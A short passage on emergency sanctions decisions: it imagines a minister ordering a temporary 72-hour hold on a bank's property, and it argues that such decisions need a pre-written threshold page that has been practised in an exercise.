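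If the bank could move the money within a day, the analysts would get twenty minutes each, the diplomat would make one call, and the minister would decide by noon. American law lets the Treasury block property while it investigates, so she could order a hold that lapses after 72 hours unless she renews it. Her staff could run the longer process during the hold, though an innocent bank would still suffer for those three days.

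Nobody can write a fresh view in ten minutes. A minister with that little time needs a page she wrote in a quieter month that sets out how sure she must be before she orders a hold and who can lift the hold. She also needs to have used the page in at least one exercise.
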